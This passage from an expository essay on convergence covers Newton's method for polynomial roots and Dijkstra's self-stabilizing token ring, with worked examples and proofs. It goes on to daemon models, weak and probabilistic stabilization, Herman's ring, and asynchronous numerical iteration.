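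The construction works because the part of each basin that contains the root extends to infinity through one or more channels. Hubbard and colleagues prove that at least one of these channels for each root is not too narrow, so a ring of closely spaced points around all the roots must put a point in a channel for every root. For large degrees, they use several rings. Some starting points may still lead to a cycle, but each root has at least one starting point that converges to it.

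For degree 100, the formula gives about 2,350 starting points. A practical list needs a whole number of rings, and Hubbard and colleagues use 2,722 points on one ring. Far fewer are often enough. In a test on 1,000 random polynomials of degree 256, they found all the roots after an average of 758 starts, compared with the more than 8,700 the formula gives. *On the Efficient Global Dynamics of Newton's Method for Complex Polynomials* (2011) reports finding all the roots of some polynomials with degrees above 100 million.

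### Shorter steps

Another remedy is damping, which means taking only part of each Newton step:

z − h f(z)/f′(z), with h between 0 and 1

Near a simple root, each damped step multiplies the error by about 1 − h, so damping with a fixed h loses quadratic convergence. It still doesn't achieve general convergence. Pal (2026) proves in *Relaxed Newton's Method as a Family of Root-finding Methods* that for every fixed h with |h − 1| < 1, real or complex, the method has an attracting cycle for some cubic with three distinct roots. The paper's example for h = 1/2 contains a sign error, but the formulas in the proof give a correct one, z³ − 3z + 8.149, for which half steps lead from −0.164 to about 1.315 and back.

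Pal also identifies polynomials for which this problem does not arise at any h in the permitted range, including those with exactly two distinct roots and those of the form zⁿ − 1.

A line search chooses a new step length at each iteration. One simple version tries the full Newton step and keeps halving it until |f| falls. Starting from 0 on z³ − 2z + 2, it accepts the first step to 1, because |f| falls from 2 to 1. It then rejects the full step back to 0 and the half step to 0.5, and accepts 0.75. This breaks the cycle, but the run still does not find the root. The next estimates are 0.842 and 0.814, and the steps then become tiny near 0.8165, where f has a local minimum of about 0.911.

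*Backtracking New Q-Newton's method* (2022) gives the general condition for real functions. A point where f′ is zero is a local minimum of f² if f and f″ have the same sign there. A method whose line search only moves downhill on f² can get stuck at such a point, even though it is not a root of f.

Recent work on global convergence mostly concerns minimization, where Newton's method looks for a point at which the slope of a function is zero. If the function is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, any such point is a minimum, but Newton's method can still diverge. For the convex function √(1 + x²), each step replaces x with −x³, so the iterates move away from the minimum at 0 whenever the starting point is more than 1 from it. Taking only a fraction h of each step raises this limit to √3 for h = 1/2 and to √19, or about 4.4, for h = 1/10, but no fixed h removes it.

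*Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) makes the same criticism of fixed damping and uses a correction that depends on the slope. The method divides the slope by the second derivative plus √(M × |slope|), where 2M bounds how quickly the second derivative can change. The added term shortens the step far from the minimum and approaches zero near it, because the slope does too. Starting from x = 10 on √(1 + x²), the corrected rule moves to about 8.5 and then 7.0, while the plain rule jumps to −1,000.

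*Global O(k⁻²) Convergence of Multilevel Gradient-Regularized Newton Methods* (2026) proves that, for convex functions, a version of the method that takes some steps on smaller approximate problems converges from any starting point, at a rate of order 1/k² after k steps. The guarantee is weaker for nonconvex functions. *A Regularized Newton Method for Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) bounds the number of steps needed to reach a point where the slope is small, but that point may not be a minimum.

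### Different meanings of "tends to converge"

The word "tend" in Flint's definition can cover many different guarantees, the strongest of which is convergence from every starting point. Newton's method cannot meet this guarantee in the complex plane for a polynomial with two or more distinct roots, even if convergence to any root counts as success. Each root has an open basin of attraction, and two or more disjoint open basins cannot cover the whole plane, so the starting points on their boundaries never converge to a root.

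Newton's method converges to a root from almost every starting point for zᵈ − a and, as Hubbard and colleagues note, for any polynomial whose roots are all real. In these cases, a random change to the estimate has zero probability of preventing convergence, though it may change which root the method reaches.

For z³ − 2z + 2, it is not even true that almost every start reaches a root, but a weaker guarantee remains. In *On the Convergence of Newton's Method*, Friedman proves that if all the roots of a polynomial of degree d lie in the disc of radius 1, the starts that reach a root fill at least some positive share of the disc of radius 2, and this minimum share depends only on d. The proven share is extremely small for large d, and the result does not identify which starts reach a root. Kantorovich's theorem and the alpha test can each certify that a particular start does. After a perturbation,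 the test can be run again on the new estimate, and passing it guarantees convergence, though not necessarily to the same root.

A proof that a method sometimes fails may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in practice. The Ehrlich–Aberth method updates estimates of all d roots together, so McMullen's theorem about single estimates does not cover it. It had always worked for its users, except in obvious cases of symmetry. Grabbel, Srkalovic and Schleicher (2026), in *The Ehrlich–Aberth root finder is not generally convergent*, proved that for every degree from 7 upwards, there is an open set of polynomials for which the method has an attracting cycle of four steps. They found one after six years, with help from the AI system Claude. They estimate that a polynomial and starting point drawn at random from a cube with sides of length 1 have a chance of less than 10⁻¹²⁷ of ending in the cycle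 they found.

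## Dijkstra's ring of machines, step by step

Dijkstra's ring of machines reaches its target from every starting state, unlike Newton's method, which fails to reach a root from some starting points in the complex plane. The proof takes only a few paragraphs, but it depends on the exact wording of the rule. One small change to the rule produces a ring that behaves identically as long as nothing goes wrong but may never recover from a fault.

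### The problem Dijkstra set

Suppose several machines share a resource that only one may use at a time. Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, gives the example of two processes that must not print on the same printer at once. One solution is to arrange the machines in a ring and pass a token around it, letting a machine use the printer only while it holds the token. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the difficulty is getting the token started, because the ring might begin with no token or several.

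Dijkstra assumed that each machine could read only its neighbours and had no shared memory of the whole ring's state to consult before moving. A machine that holds a token therefore cannot detect whether another machine further round the ring also holds one.

In Dijkstra's model, a token is a privilege, or permission to move, and the daemon picks which privileged machine moves next. Dijkstra placed four conditions on the legitimate states:

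1. In every legitimate state, at least one privilege is present.
2. Every possible move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
3. Every privilege is present in at least one legitimate state.
4. For any two legitimate states, some sequence of moves leads from one to the other.

The third condition excludes designs that keep order by never letting some machine move. The fourth excludes designs with two separate patterns of correct behaviour, where a fault could switch the network permanently from one to the other.

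Dijkstra defined the ring's legitimate states as those with exactly one privilege. A self-stabilizing ring must therefore reach one of these states from any starting state, whichever machines the daemon picks to move.

### The rule

Number the machines from 0 to n − 1. Each holds a whole number from 0 to K − 1 and reads the number held by its left neighbour. The left neighbour of machine 0 is machine n − 1, which closes the ring. There are two kinds of move:

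- Machine 0 may move when its number equals its left neighbour's. It then adds 1 to its own number, going from K − 1 back to 0.
- Any other machine may move when its number differs from its left neighbour's. It then copies its left neighbour's number.

Dijkstra's October 1973 manuscript *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* explains how he arrived at this. He had spent months alternating between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. His breakthrough came when he realized that the machines could not, in general, all be identical, so he made one of them an exception. He also decided that only a machine with a privilege should be able to change its state, and that doing so should end its privilege.

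Counters seemed a natural way to record progress, but a machine with finitely many states can only count modulo K. Such a counter has no largest value, so Dijkstra could not measure progress by a maximum. He could still check whether two numbers were equal, and he defined the privileges by that check.

The published paper omitted the proof and most of this reasoning. It also gave two other constructions, one needing at most four states per machine and the other at most three, however long the ring is, but in both most machines must read both neighbours. Dijkstra wrote that he had been told that a system of two computers sharing resources over a primitive channel was using the K-state rule within weeks of its discovery.

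Few people noticed the paper until Lamport called it Dijkstra's most brilliant published work in a 1983 talk at PODC, a conference on distributed computing (the talk is transcribed in *Solved Problems, Unsolved Problems and Non-Problems in Concurrency*, 1984). In 2002 PODC gave the paper its influential-paper award, which is now named after Dijkstra.

### A run with four machines

This example has four machines and K = 4. Each state lists the machines' numbers in order, starting with machine 0. The ring starts at (2, 0, 3, 1), and the daemon picks machines 3, 2, 1 and 2 in that order.

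| Machine that moves | State afterwards | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0, 3, 1) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | (2, 0, 3, 3) | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0, 3) | 1 and 3 |
| 1 | (2, 2, 0, 3) | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2, 3) | 3 |

*Understanding Self-Stabilization in Distributed Systems Part I* (Ghosh, 1990) describes both ways the run loses privileges. An ordinary machine normally passes its privilege to the right when it moves. When machine 3 moves first, the privilege should pass to machine 0, but machine 0 holds 2 and its left neighbour now holds 3, so machine 0 gets no privilege. Ghosh calls this absorption by the exceptional machine. In the last move, machine 2 passes its privilege to machine 3, which already has one, and the two become one. Ghosh calls this a collision. Collisions alone would not guarantee that only one privilege remains, because a daemon could keep two privileges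 moving round the ring without letting them meet.

After the fourth move only machine 3 can move, so the daemon no longer has a choice. Machine 3 copies the 2, giving (2, 2, 2, 2). Machine 0 then moves to give (3, 2, 2, 2), and the 3 spreads through (3, 3, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3, 2) to (3, 3, 3, 3). The values 0, 1 and 2 then spread in the same way, and the ring returns to (2, 2, 2, 2) 16 moves after first reaching it.

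Other orders would also have worked. If machine 1 moves first and then machine 2, the ring goes from (2, 0, 3, 1) to (2, 2, 3, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 1), reaching one privilege in two moves. Trying every order from this start shows that the ring always reaches one privilege in two to four moves.

### Why every run succeeds

The following proof assumes that K is at least n. Most of its steps appear in *A Note on K-State Self-Stabilization in a Ring with K = N* (Fokkink, Hoepman and Pang, 2005).

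Some machine can always move. If none of machines 1 to n − 1 has a privilege, each holds the same number as its left neighbour, so all the numbers in the ring are equal. Machine 0 then holds the same number as machine n − 1, so it has a privilege.

The number of privileges never rises. A machine loses its privilege when it moves, and only its right neighbour reads its number, so at most one new privilege appears. Closure also holds, meaning that a ring with exactly one privilege will always have exactly one. When the only privileged machine moves, it loses its privilege, but some machine must still have one, and it can only be the right neighbour.

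Machine 0 must move repeatedly. While it stays still, machine 1 can copy its number at most once, machine 2 can move at most twice, machine 3 at most three times, and so on. The other machines can therefore make at most 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 moves before machine 0 is the only one with a privilege. For four machines, the limit is six moves.

The last step uses a number that machines 1 to n − 1 don't hold. They hold at most n − 1 different numbers, and K is at least n, so at least one number c is missing. These machines only copy, so c can't appear among them until machine 0 holds it. Machine 0 steps through all K numbers in order, so it eventually holds c while no other machine does.

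Machine 0 now has to wait until machine n − 1 also holds c. The number can get there only by passing through machines 1, 2 and so on round the ring. A machine that has copied c can't change again during this time, because its left neighbour still holds c. So when c reaches machine n − 1, every machine holds c, and only machine 0 has a privilege. This is a legitimate state, and by closure the ring stays in legitimate states.

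In the run above, machines 1 to 3 start with 0, 3 and 1, which leaves 2 as the missing number. Machine 0 already holds 2, so the ring stabilizes before machine 0 moves.

For a small ring, a computer can check every initial state instead. Fokkink and colleagues cite such a check by Tsuchiya and co-workers for rings of four to nine machines. The proof covers rings of every size, and Fokkink and colleagues verified their version with the proof checker PVS.

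### The longest possible delay

The proof shows that the daemon can't prevent convergence, but it can delay it. Apt and Shoja (2019), in *Self-Stabilization Through the Lens of Game Theory*, treated the machines as players in a game and found the exact worst case,

(3n + 1)(n − 2)/2 moves

to reach a state with one privilege. This is 13 for four machines, 124 for ten and 14,749 for a hundred. The formula is not exact for three machines, where it gives 5. Apt and Shoja prove separately that a ring of three never needs more than two.

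With four machines, a run of 13 moves can start from (0, 2, 1, 0). The number missing from machines 1 to 3 is 3, and machine 0 has to go through 1 and 2 to reach it. The daemon picks machines 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, three times over. The states at the end of the three rounds are

(1, 1, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 2, 1)

The daemon then picks machine 3, which copies the 2, and the state becomes (3, 3, 2, 2). All the earlier states in the run have at least two privileges. This daemon makes machine 0 introduce a new number as soon as it can, while the old numbers are still moving round the ring. A different daemon could have stabilized the ring from the same start in two moves, by picking machine 1 and then machine 2.

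### How many numbers the machines need

The proof assumed K ≥ n, but K = n − 1 is enough for a ring of three or more machines. Hoepman (1999) gave a short proof of this in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K=N* and presented the result as contrary to common belief. The title uses Dijkstra's numbering of the machines from 0 to N, so K = N is the same as K = n − 1.

The difficulty is that machines 1 to n − 1 might hold all n − 1 numbers between them, leaving none missing. Hoepman solves this by waiting until machine n − 1 has just moved. It then holds the same number as machine n − 2, so machines 1 to n − 1 hold at most n − 2 different numbers. At least one number is missing, and the rest of the proof applies.

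Fokkink and colleagues later pointed out that Dijkstra had already stated this limit in a note to the 1974 paper. Dijkstra had also written that smaller values of K have counterexamples, without printing one, and Fokkink and colleagues supplied one. With four machines it uses K = 2 and starts from (0, 1, 0, 1). The daemon picks machines 3, 2, 1 and 0, giving

(0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0)

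Every 0 has become a 1 and every 1 a 0. Repeating the four moves restores the starting state. Every state in this loop has three privileges, so the ring never stabilizes, even though every machine gets its turn.

### Small changes that break the ring

The simplest change is to make machine 0 copy its left neighbour, like all the others. From (2, 0, 3, 1), moves by machines 1, 2 and 3 then lead to (2, 2, 2, 2). Every machine now has the same value as its left neighbour, so none can move and nobody can use the printer.

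Apt and Shoja describe a less obvious failure. In Dijkstra's rule, machine 0 waits until its number equals its left neighbour's and then adds 1. Suppose that machine 0 instead moves whenever its number is not already one more than its left neighbour's, and sets it to one more. With three machines and K = 3, the daemon can then take the ring through

(2, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0), (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 2), (1, 1, 2), (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1)

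and back to (2, 0, 0) on the ninth move. Every one of these states has two privileges.

The altered rule and the original behave identically on a ring that is already running properly. When all the numbers are equal, both rules let machine 0 move by adding 1 to its number. While the new number is travelling round the ring, machine n − 1 still holds the old one, so machine 0 is exactly one ahead and neither rule lets it move. A test that started both rings in the state (0, 0, 0) and ran them without faults would therefore show no difference, however long it lasted.

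The difference matters after a fault. Under Dijkstra's rule, machine 0 keeps its number until machine n − 1 holds the same one. If no other machine held that number at first, as with c in the proof, this can happen only after each machine in turn has copied it. Under the altered rule, any unexpected number in machine n − 1 lets machine 0 move early. The last step of the proof then fails, because machine 0 may drop c before every other machine has copied it.

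Machine 0 must also take the numbers in a fixed order. Apt and Shoja show that if it can switch to any other number, a ring of four or more machines can run forever without stabilizing, no matter how many numbers are available. With four machines, machine 0 can alternate between 0 and 1, which produces the same loop as K = 2. Adding 1 each time prevents this because machine 0 then eventually reaches the missing number.

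### Two candidates for the target

Dijkstra's choice of legitimate states does not quite satisfy his fourth condition. The run from (2, 0, 3, 1) reached (2, 2, 2, 3), which has exactly one privilege and is therefore legitimate. The ring then moved to (2, 2, 2, 2), but no sequence of moves leads from there back to (2, 2, 2, 3).

A new count for n = K = 4 shows how common such states are. The ring has 4⁴ = 256 states. We can count the privileges in each by fixing the number in machine 0, which has four possible values, and looking at the three differences between neighbouring machines, from machine 0 to machine 3. Each difference is 0, 1, 2 or 3, modulo 4.

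If all three differences are 0, only machine 0 has a privilege. If exactly one difference is not 0, only the machine at that point has a privilege. The nonzero difference can be in any of three places and have any of three values, which makes nine arrangements, so 4 × (1 + 9) = 40 states have exactly one privilege.

Only 16 of these states recur. In a settled ring, each new number replaces the number just below it, so the only nonzero difference is −1, or 3 modulo 4. That leaves three arrangements instead of nine, and 4 × (1 + 3) = 16 states, the same 16 that the ring visited between one (2, 2, 2, 2) and the next.

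| Kind of state | Number of states |
|---|---|
| One privilege, recurs forever | 16 |
| One privilege, never recurs | 24 |
| Two privileges | 72 |
| Three privileges | 120 |
| Four privileges | 24 |
| Total | 256 |

Dijkstra's first three conditions hold for all 40 states with one privilege, but the fourth holds only for the 16 that recur. Whenever K is greater than 2, some states have one privilege but a difference other than −1, and the ring can't return to them. With ten machines and K = 10, 820 of the ten billion states have one privilege, and 100 of those recur.

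Later definitions of the legitimate states vary. Apt and Shoja keep Dijkstra's larger set, while Hoepman and the *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* use the smaller one. Fokkink and colleagues use both, calling a state "stable" if it has one privilege and "legitimate" if it also has the recurring form.

Lamport evidently means the smaller set too, but the formula in his chapter gives the machines on the right a number one higher than machine 0's instead of one lower. Read literally, the formula defines a set that isn't closed, because the ring leaves it as soon as machine 0 moves. For example, the set includes (2, 2, 2, 2) but not the next state, (3, 2, 2, 2). The slip doesn't affect the algorithm or the number of states in the set.

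The choice of target can change the recovery time. In the 13-move run, the state before the last move was (3, 3, 2, 1). If the daemon then picks machine 2 instead of machine 3, the result is (3, 3, 3, 1). This state has one privilege, so the ring has reached Dijkstra's target in 13 moves, but it needs a fourteenth to reach one of the 16 recurring states.

For sharing a printer, the larger set is the natural target, because each of its 40 states lets exactly one machine print, and so does every state that follows. Someone who watched the ring run without knowing its purpose would more likely pick out the 16 states it keeps visiting.

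Both sets satisfy Flint's definition. The ring reaches each of them from all 256 states and returns to each after a transient fault, and each is smaller than the basin. The set of 112 states with at most two privileges also qualifies, since the number of privileges never rises, though it would be useless for sharing a printer. The 16 recurring states are the smallest set that satisfies both convergence and closure. The ring visits all 16 in a single loop, so any set that it enters and never leaves must contain them all.

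### A target that keeps moving

The ring keeps changing state even when it is working perfectly. Some self-stabilizing algorithms settle into a state that no longer changes, which *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* calls silent self-stabilization. A silent ring would be useless here because each machine must keep getting a turn. Newton's method for z³ − 2z + 2 failed to find a root when it alternated endlessly between 0 and 1, whereas the ring is meant to loop endlessly through 16 states.

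So a test for whether the ring has recovered must check whether the state of the whole ring belongs to the target, rather than whether the state has stopped changing. No machine can do this alone, and storing the answer would not help because, as the *Notes* point out, a fault could set a bit meaning "everything is OK" when everything is broken. The machines therefore keep applying the same rule whether or not the ring has recovered.

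The printer is also unprotected while the ring recovers. Suppose the ring is at (2, 2, 2, 2) and a fault changes machine 2's number to 0. In the new state, (2, 2, 0, 2), machines 0, 2 and 3 all have privileges, so all three might try to print at once. Self-stabilization guarantees only that this will stop after a limited number of moves.

The ring also may not resume where it left off. If machine 2 moves first, it copies the 2 from machine 1 and undoes the fault in one step. If machines 0, 3, 2, 1 and 3 move instead, in that order, the ring rejoins its loop at (3, 3, 2, 2), two moves past where the fault struck. The two outcomes are equally good for sharing a printer, but not for a program that uses machine 0's number to count how many times the token has gone round.

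## Who chooses the next step

The rule x/2 + 1 allows only one run from each starting number, whereas Dijkstra's ring can run in many ways from most states, depending on the daemon's choices. To say that such a system "tends to evolve" towards a target, one first has to specify which choices the daemon may make and whether every resulting run must reach the target or only some.

### Kinds of daemon

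The daemon in Dijkstra's ring moves one machine at a time. Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, treat a daemon more generally, as a condition that a run must meet. Some conditions limit how many machines move in one step:

- Under a central daemon, exactly one privileged machine moves.
- Under a synchronous daemon, every privileged machine moves.
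- Under a distributed daemon, any number of privileged machines may move, as long as at least one does.

Others limit how long a machine may have to wait:

- A strongly fair daemon eventually picks any machine that has a privilege infinitely often, even if the machine keeps losing it in between.
- A weakly fair daemon eventually picks any machine that keeps its privilege without a break.
- An unfair daemon may ignore a machine forever, as long as another machine can move.

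Machines that move in the same step all read the state from before that step. An unfair distributed daemon can produce every possible run, so an algorithm that self-stabilizes under it also self-stabilizes under every other daemon.

### Two neighbours that both change colour

Suppose two neighbouring machines must have different colours, 0 and 1. A machine may switch colour if its neighbour has the same one. Under a central daemon, one move takes (0, 0) to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither machine can then move. Under a synchronous daemon, both machines switch, so the state alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) forever. A distributed daemon can produce either run. A fairness condition does not rule out this loop, because both machines move at every step.

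Devismes and colleagues also give a rule with the opposite problem, where the target is (1, 1). A machine holding 0 may change to 1 if its neighbour holds 0, and a machine holding 1 must change back to 0 if its neighbour holds 0. A synchronous daemon takes (0, 0) to (1, 1) in one step, and the run ends there. A central daemon moves only one machine, giving (1, 0), and the only move from there leads back to (0, 0). A central daemon is therefore not always easier to design for.

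According to Tixeuil, no deterministic algorithm can colour every network, but one can if neighbours never move in the same step. One also can if each machine has its own fixed number, as in the colouring rule that Cohen, Manoussakis and Pilard (2026) use in *From State to Link-Register Model*. A machine changes colour only if a neighbour with the same colour has a larger number, and it then takes the smallest colour that no neighbour is using. The machine with the largest number never moves. Once all the machines with larger numbers have stopped, any other machine moves at most once more, so every run ends in a proper colouring, whatever the daemon does. The proof assumes that faults never change the numbers.

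### Every run or some run

Self-stabilization requires every run to reach a legitimate state. *The Theory of Weak Stabilization* (Gouda, 2001) proposed a weaker property, weak stabilization, which keeps closure but requires only that some run from each state reach a legitimate state. The two colour-switching machines are weakly stabilizing under a distributed daemon, because from (0, 0) the daemon might move only one of them.

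Devismes and colleagues compare the daemon to an adversary in the definition of self-stabilization and to a friend in the definition of weak stabilization. Giving the daemon more choices makes self-stabilization harder to achieve and weak stabilization easier. Under a synchronous daemon, a deterministic system has only one run from each state, so the two properties are equivalent.

Gouda's reason for the weaker property was that real implementations add delays, and a delay can destroy self-stabilization. In his example, two binary variables u and v must become equal, and either may copy the other when they differ. A single copy is enough. Now suppose that the rules read d, a delayed copy of v, and that a separate action brings d up to date. Start with u = v = 0 and d = 1:

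1. u copies d and becomes 1.
2. d copies v and becomes 0.
3. v copies u and becomes 1.

The result, u = v = 1 and d = 0, is the starting state with 0 and 1 exchanged, so the same three moves can repeat forever without all three variables agreeing. (Gouda's version has another variable that records the common value, but this variable does not affect the loop.) A run that begins by updating d reaches agreement immediately, so the system still stabilizes weakly. Gouda proved that, under a condition on the target, adding a delay always preserves weak stabilization.

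He also proved that a weakly stabilizing system with finitely many states is certain to converge if, whenever a run visits a state infinitely often, it also takes every possible move from that state infinitely often. Ordinary strong fairness, which only guarantees each machine its turn, does not guarantee convergence.

Devismes and colleagues show the difference with a ring of six identical machines. Each machine holds a number from 0 to 3, and it has a token unless its number is one more than its predecessor's, modulo 4. It passes the token on by changing its number to that value. The ring always has at least one token. If it had none, every number would be one more than its predecessor's, modulo 4, so a full trip around the ring would add 6. But the trip ends at the number it started from, so the total must be a multiple of 4, and 6 is not.

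If two tokens start on opposite sides of this ring and the daemon moves them alternately, the gap between them keeps switching between three machines and two. Every machine gets to move, but the tokens never meet. Gouda's condition excludes this run because the token behind never moves twice in a row, although it always could.

### Convergence with probability one

A third guarantee lies between "every run" and "some run". A system is probabilistically self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state with probability 1 from every starting state. Suppose the two colour-switching machines are tied and the daemon chooses with equal probability to move the left one, the right one or both. They are still tied after k steps with probability (1/3)ᵏ, so an endless tie, though possible, has probability zero.

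Devismes and colleagues prove that every weakly stabilizing system with finitely many states converges with probability 1 if the daemon chooses at random in this way. Each state has a route to the target, and because there are finitely many states, these routes have a maximum length and a minimum probability. A run therefore gets repeated chances to follow such a route, each with at least that minimum probability.

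For Newton's method, "almost every" referred to starting points. Here it refers to different runs from the same starting point.

### Why identical machines may never choose a leader

Weak stabilization also matters because some problems have no deterministic self-stabilizing solution. Devismes and colleagues prove this for leader election on a chain of four machines that run the same program, where exactly one machine must end up marked as the leader.

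Suppose a chain of four machines starts in states a, b, b, a. The two end machines have the same state, and their neighbors' states match. Either both can move or neither can, and if they move together they make the same change. The same is true of the two middle machines. Under a synchronous daemon, the chain therefore stays symmetric, and whenever one machine is marked as leader, the machine in the mirrored position is too.

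The argument depends on these conditions:

- The machines have no identifiers, and their programs use no random numbers.
- The daemon is allowed to move matching machines together.
- The network has a symmetry that moves every machine, and the links' local labels and the starting state share it.

Reversing a chain of five machines leaves the middle one in place, so that machine can become the leader. A chain of four has two middle machines and needs some way to choose between them. A central daemon lets only one machine move at a time, so whichever moves first breaks the tie.

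A central daemon isn't always enough, however. In a ring of six identical deterministic machines, each machine might start in the same state as the one opposite, and the daemon might always pick a machine and then the one opposite. The first move doesn't change anything the second machine reads, so the second machine makes the same move and the two match again. The privileges are symmetrical after every such pair of moves, so the ring can never keep exactly one. A similar argument works for any ring whose size is not prime, using evenly spaced groups of machines. Dijkstra's ring avoids the problem because machine 0 follows a different rule.

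### Herman's ring

Random choices can break the symmetry without an exceptional machine. In Ted Herman's ring, which Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015) analyse in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, an odd number N of identical machines each hold one bit. A machine has a token if its bit equals that of its anticlockwise neighbour. At each step, all the machines act together:

- A machine without a token keeps its bit.
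- A machine with a token flips its bit with probability 1/2, which passes the token clockwise, and otherwise keeps both.

If a machine keeps a token and receives another, both disappear. The number of tokens is always odd, because the bit must change an even number of times around the ring. So at least one token always remains, and a ring with a single token never gains another.

In the smallest case, three machines all hold 0, so each has a token. After the coin flips, their bits are all equal again with probability 1/4. Otherwise one bit differs from the other two, which leaves one token. The average time to reach a single token is therefore 4/3 steps.

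For three tokens separated by gaps g₀, g₁ and g₂ in a ring of N machines, the exact average is

4g₀g₁g₂/N steps

The average time is longest when the gaps are equal, at 4N²/27 steps. With 99 machines, three tokens spaced 33 apart take 1,452 steps on average. McIver and Morgan conjectured that no other starting arrangement takes longer on average, however many tokens it has. Bruna and colleagues proved this about ten years later, and *Generalized solution for the Herman Protocol Conjecture* (2015) gives an independent proof. With more tokens, more collisions have to happen, but the tokens also start closer together.

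Herman's algorithm still stabilizes when the timing is random. *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011) bounds the average stabilization time for an asynchronous version at about 0.16N²/λ, where λ is the rate at which tokens move. However, no version is guaranteed to stabilize by a fixed deadline. In the three-machine ring, all three tokens survive k steps with probability 4⁻ᵏ, which is never zero.

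Devismes and colleagues use the coin flip as a general fix. Each machine that the daemon picks tosses a coin and moves only if it lands heads. For the two colour-switching machines, this ends the tie with probability 1/2 at each step, whether the daemon picks one machine or both. They prove that, with this change, any weakly stabilizing system with finitely many states converges with probability 1 under a synchronous daemon and still converges under a random one.

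This does not hold for every daemon. In the six-machine ring with two opposite tokens, a daemon whose choices can depend on the results of the tosses can keep picking one token's machine until that token moves, then do the same with the other, so the tokens still take turns moving and never meet.

### The same problem in numerical iteration

A numerical method with several variables also needs an order of updates. Consider the rule

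new x = 0.6x + 0.6y

new y = −0.6x + 0.6y

whose only fixed point is (0, 0). If both variables change together, the new value of x² + y² is 0.72 times the old one. The distance to the fixed point therefore shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 at each step. This factor is the spectral radius of the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

If x is updated many times while y stays the same, x settles at 1.5y. If y is then updated many times, it settles at −1.5x, which is −2.25 times its earlier value. Starting from (1, 1), x goes to 1.5, y to −2.25, x to −3.375 and y to about 5.06. The estimates grow without limit even though both variables keep being updated.

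Four updates of x followed by four of y are enough to make the estimates grow, by about 43% per round in the long run. With three of each, they still shrink, by about 10% per round.

If a coin toss instead decides which variable to update, the average of x² + y² after one update is exactly 0.86 times its previous value, so the estimates converge to (0, 0) with probability 1.

In large computations, separate processors often update different variables without waiting for one another. *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure* (2026) uses a model in which a processor may work from values up to a fixed number of iterations old. Chazan and Miranker (1969), in *Chaotic relaxation*, studied linear iterations of this kind. Their condition, as *Asynchronous parareal time discretization for partial differential equations* (2021) states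 it, is that asynchronous iteration with a matrix M converges if and only if

ρ(|M|) < 1

where |M| replaces every entry of M with its absolute value and ρ is the spectral radius. Simultaneous updating needs only ρ(M) < 1. In the example every entry of |M| is 0.6, so ρ(|M|) is 1.2 and the condition fails.

Replacing 0.6 with 0.4 throughout brings ρ(|M|) down to 0.8. Ignoring signs, each new value is then at most 0.8 times the larger of the two values it came from. If x and y both start between −1 and 1, they eventually both lie between −0.8 and 0.8, then between −0.64 and 0.64, and so on. This holds for any fair order of updates, provided that old values eventually go out of use.

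Dimitri Bertsekas generalized this argument to nonlinear rules in 1983. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) lists the conditions of his theorem, which require a sequence of nonempty sets S(0), S(1), S(2), … such that:

- Each set contains the next.
- If one takes a point from each set in turn, the points converge to the fixed point.
- Updating all the components of a point in S(k) gives a point in S(k + 1).
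- Each set is a box, meaning that the values it allows for one component do not depend on the values of the others.

Asynchronous iteration then converges from every start in S(0). *Dynamic Asynchronous Iterations* (2020) explains that the theorem covers asynchronous runs because the sets are boxes. In the 0.6 example, simultaneous updating shrinks discs around (0, 0), and discs are not boxes. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the disc of radius 1, but a processor that combines x from the first with y from the second works from (1, 1), which lies outside it.

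The best setting for simultaneous updates may be a poor choice for asynchronous ones. *Asynchronous Richardson iterations* (2020) studies a linear solver with a parameter β that controls how much the previous step influences the next. On slowly converging problems, the best β for simultaneous updates is close to 1, but the proof of asynchronous convergence covers only β below a limit close to 0. *A Distributed Asynchronous Generalized Momentum Algorithm Without Delay Bounds* (2025) instead changes the method so that each processor performs two updates as a single step. The combined step contracts and satisfies the box conditions, however old the values become.

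### Moving an algorithm to another execution model

Besides the daemon, an execution model specifies what a machine can read and write in a single step. In Dijkstra's model, a machine reads its neighbours' current states and changes its own state in the same step. Cohen and colleagues compare this with models in which machines communicate through registers, small pieces of shared memory on the links between them. One machine writes a value and its neighbour reads it later, perhaps after the first machine has changed again. This kind of delay broke Gouda's example.

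Cohen and colleagues give procedures, called transformers, that convert algorithms from Dijkstra's model to these register models. The daemon that the converted algorithm can tolerate depends on whether a machine can read the registers it writes. If it can, it checks them and rewrites only the wrong ones, so the converted algorithm works under an unfair distributed daemon and can stop once it has finished.

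If a machine can't read its own registers, it can't detect whether a fault has corrupted them, so it has to keep rewriting them forever. This means every machine can always move, and an unfair daemon could let one machine rewrite its registers endlessly while the others wait. This version therefore needs a weakly fair daemon.

If an algorithm needs weak fairness to converge, the number of steps it takes cannot be bounded, as Devismes, Ilcinkas and Johnen point out in *Optimized Silent Self-Stabilizing Scheme for Tree-based Constructions*. The daemon can postpone a necessary move arbitrarily long while other machines make useless ones. Speed can still be measured in rounds. A round ends once every machine that was privileged at the start of the round has moved or lost its privilege.

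In *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms*, Kakugawa, Kamei and colleagues (2025) make algorithms simpler by letting a machine change its neighbours' variables as well as its own. Two machines can then pair up in a single move, which gives a simple algorithm for pairing machines until no two unpaired neighbours remain. But two machines might try to write to the same variable at once, so the model allows only a central daemon. To run these algorithms on machines that exchange messages, Kakugawa and colleagues use random votes to choose machines that are far enough apart to move safely at the same time.

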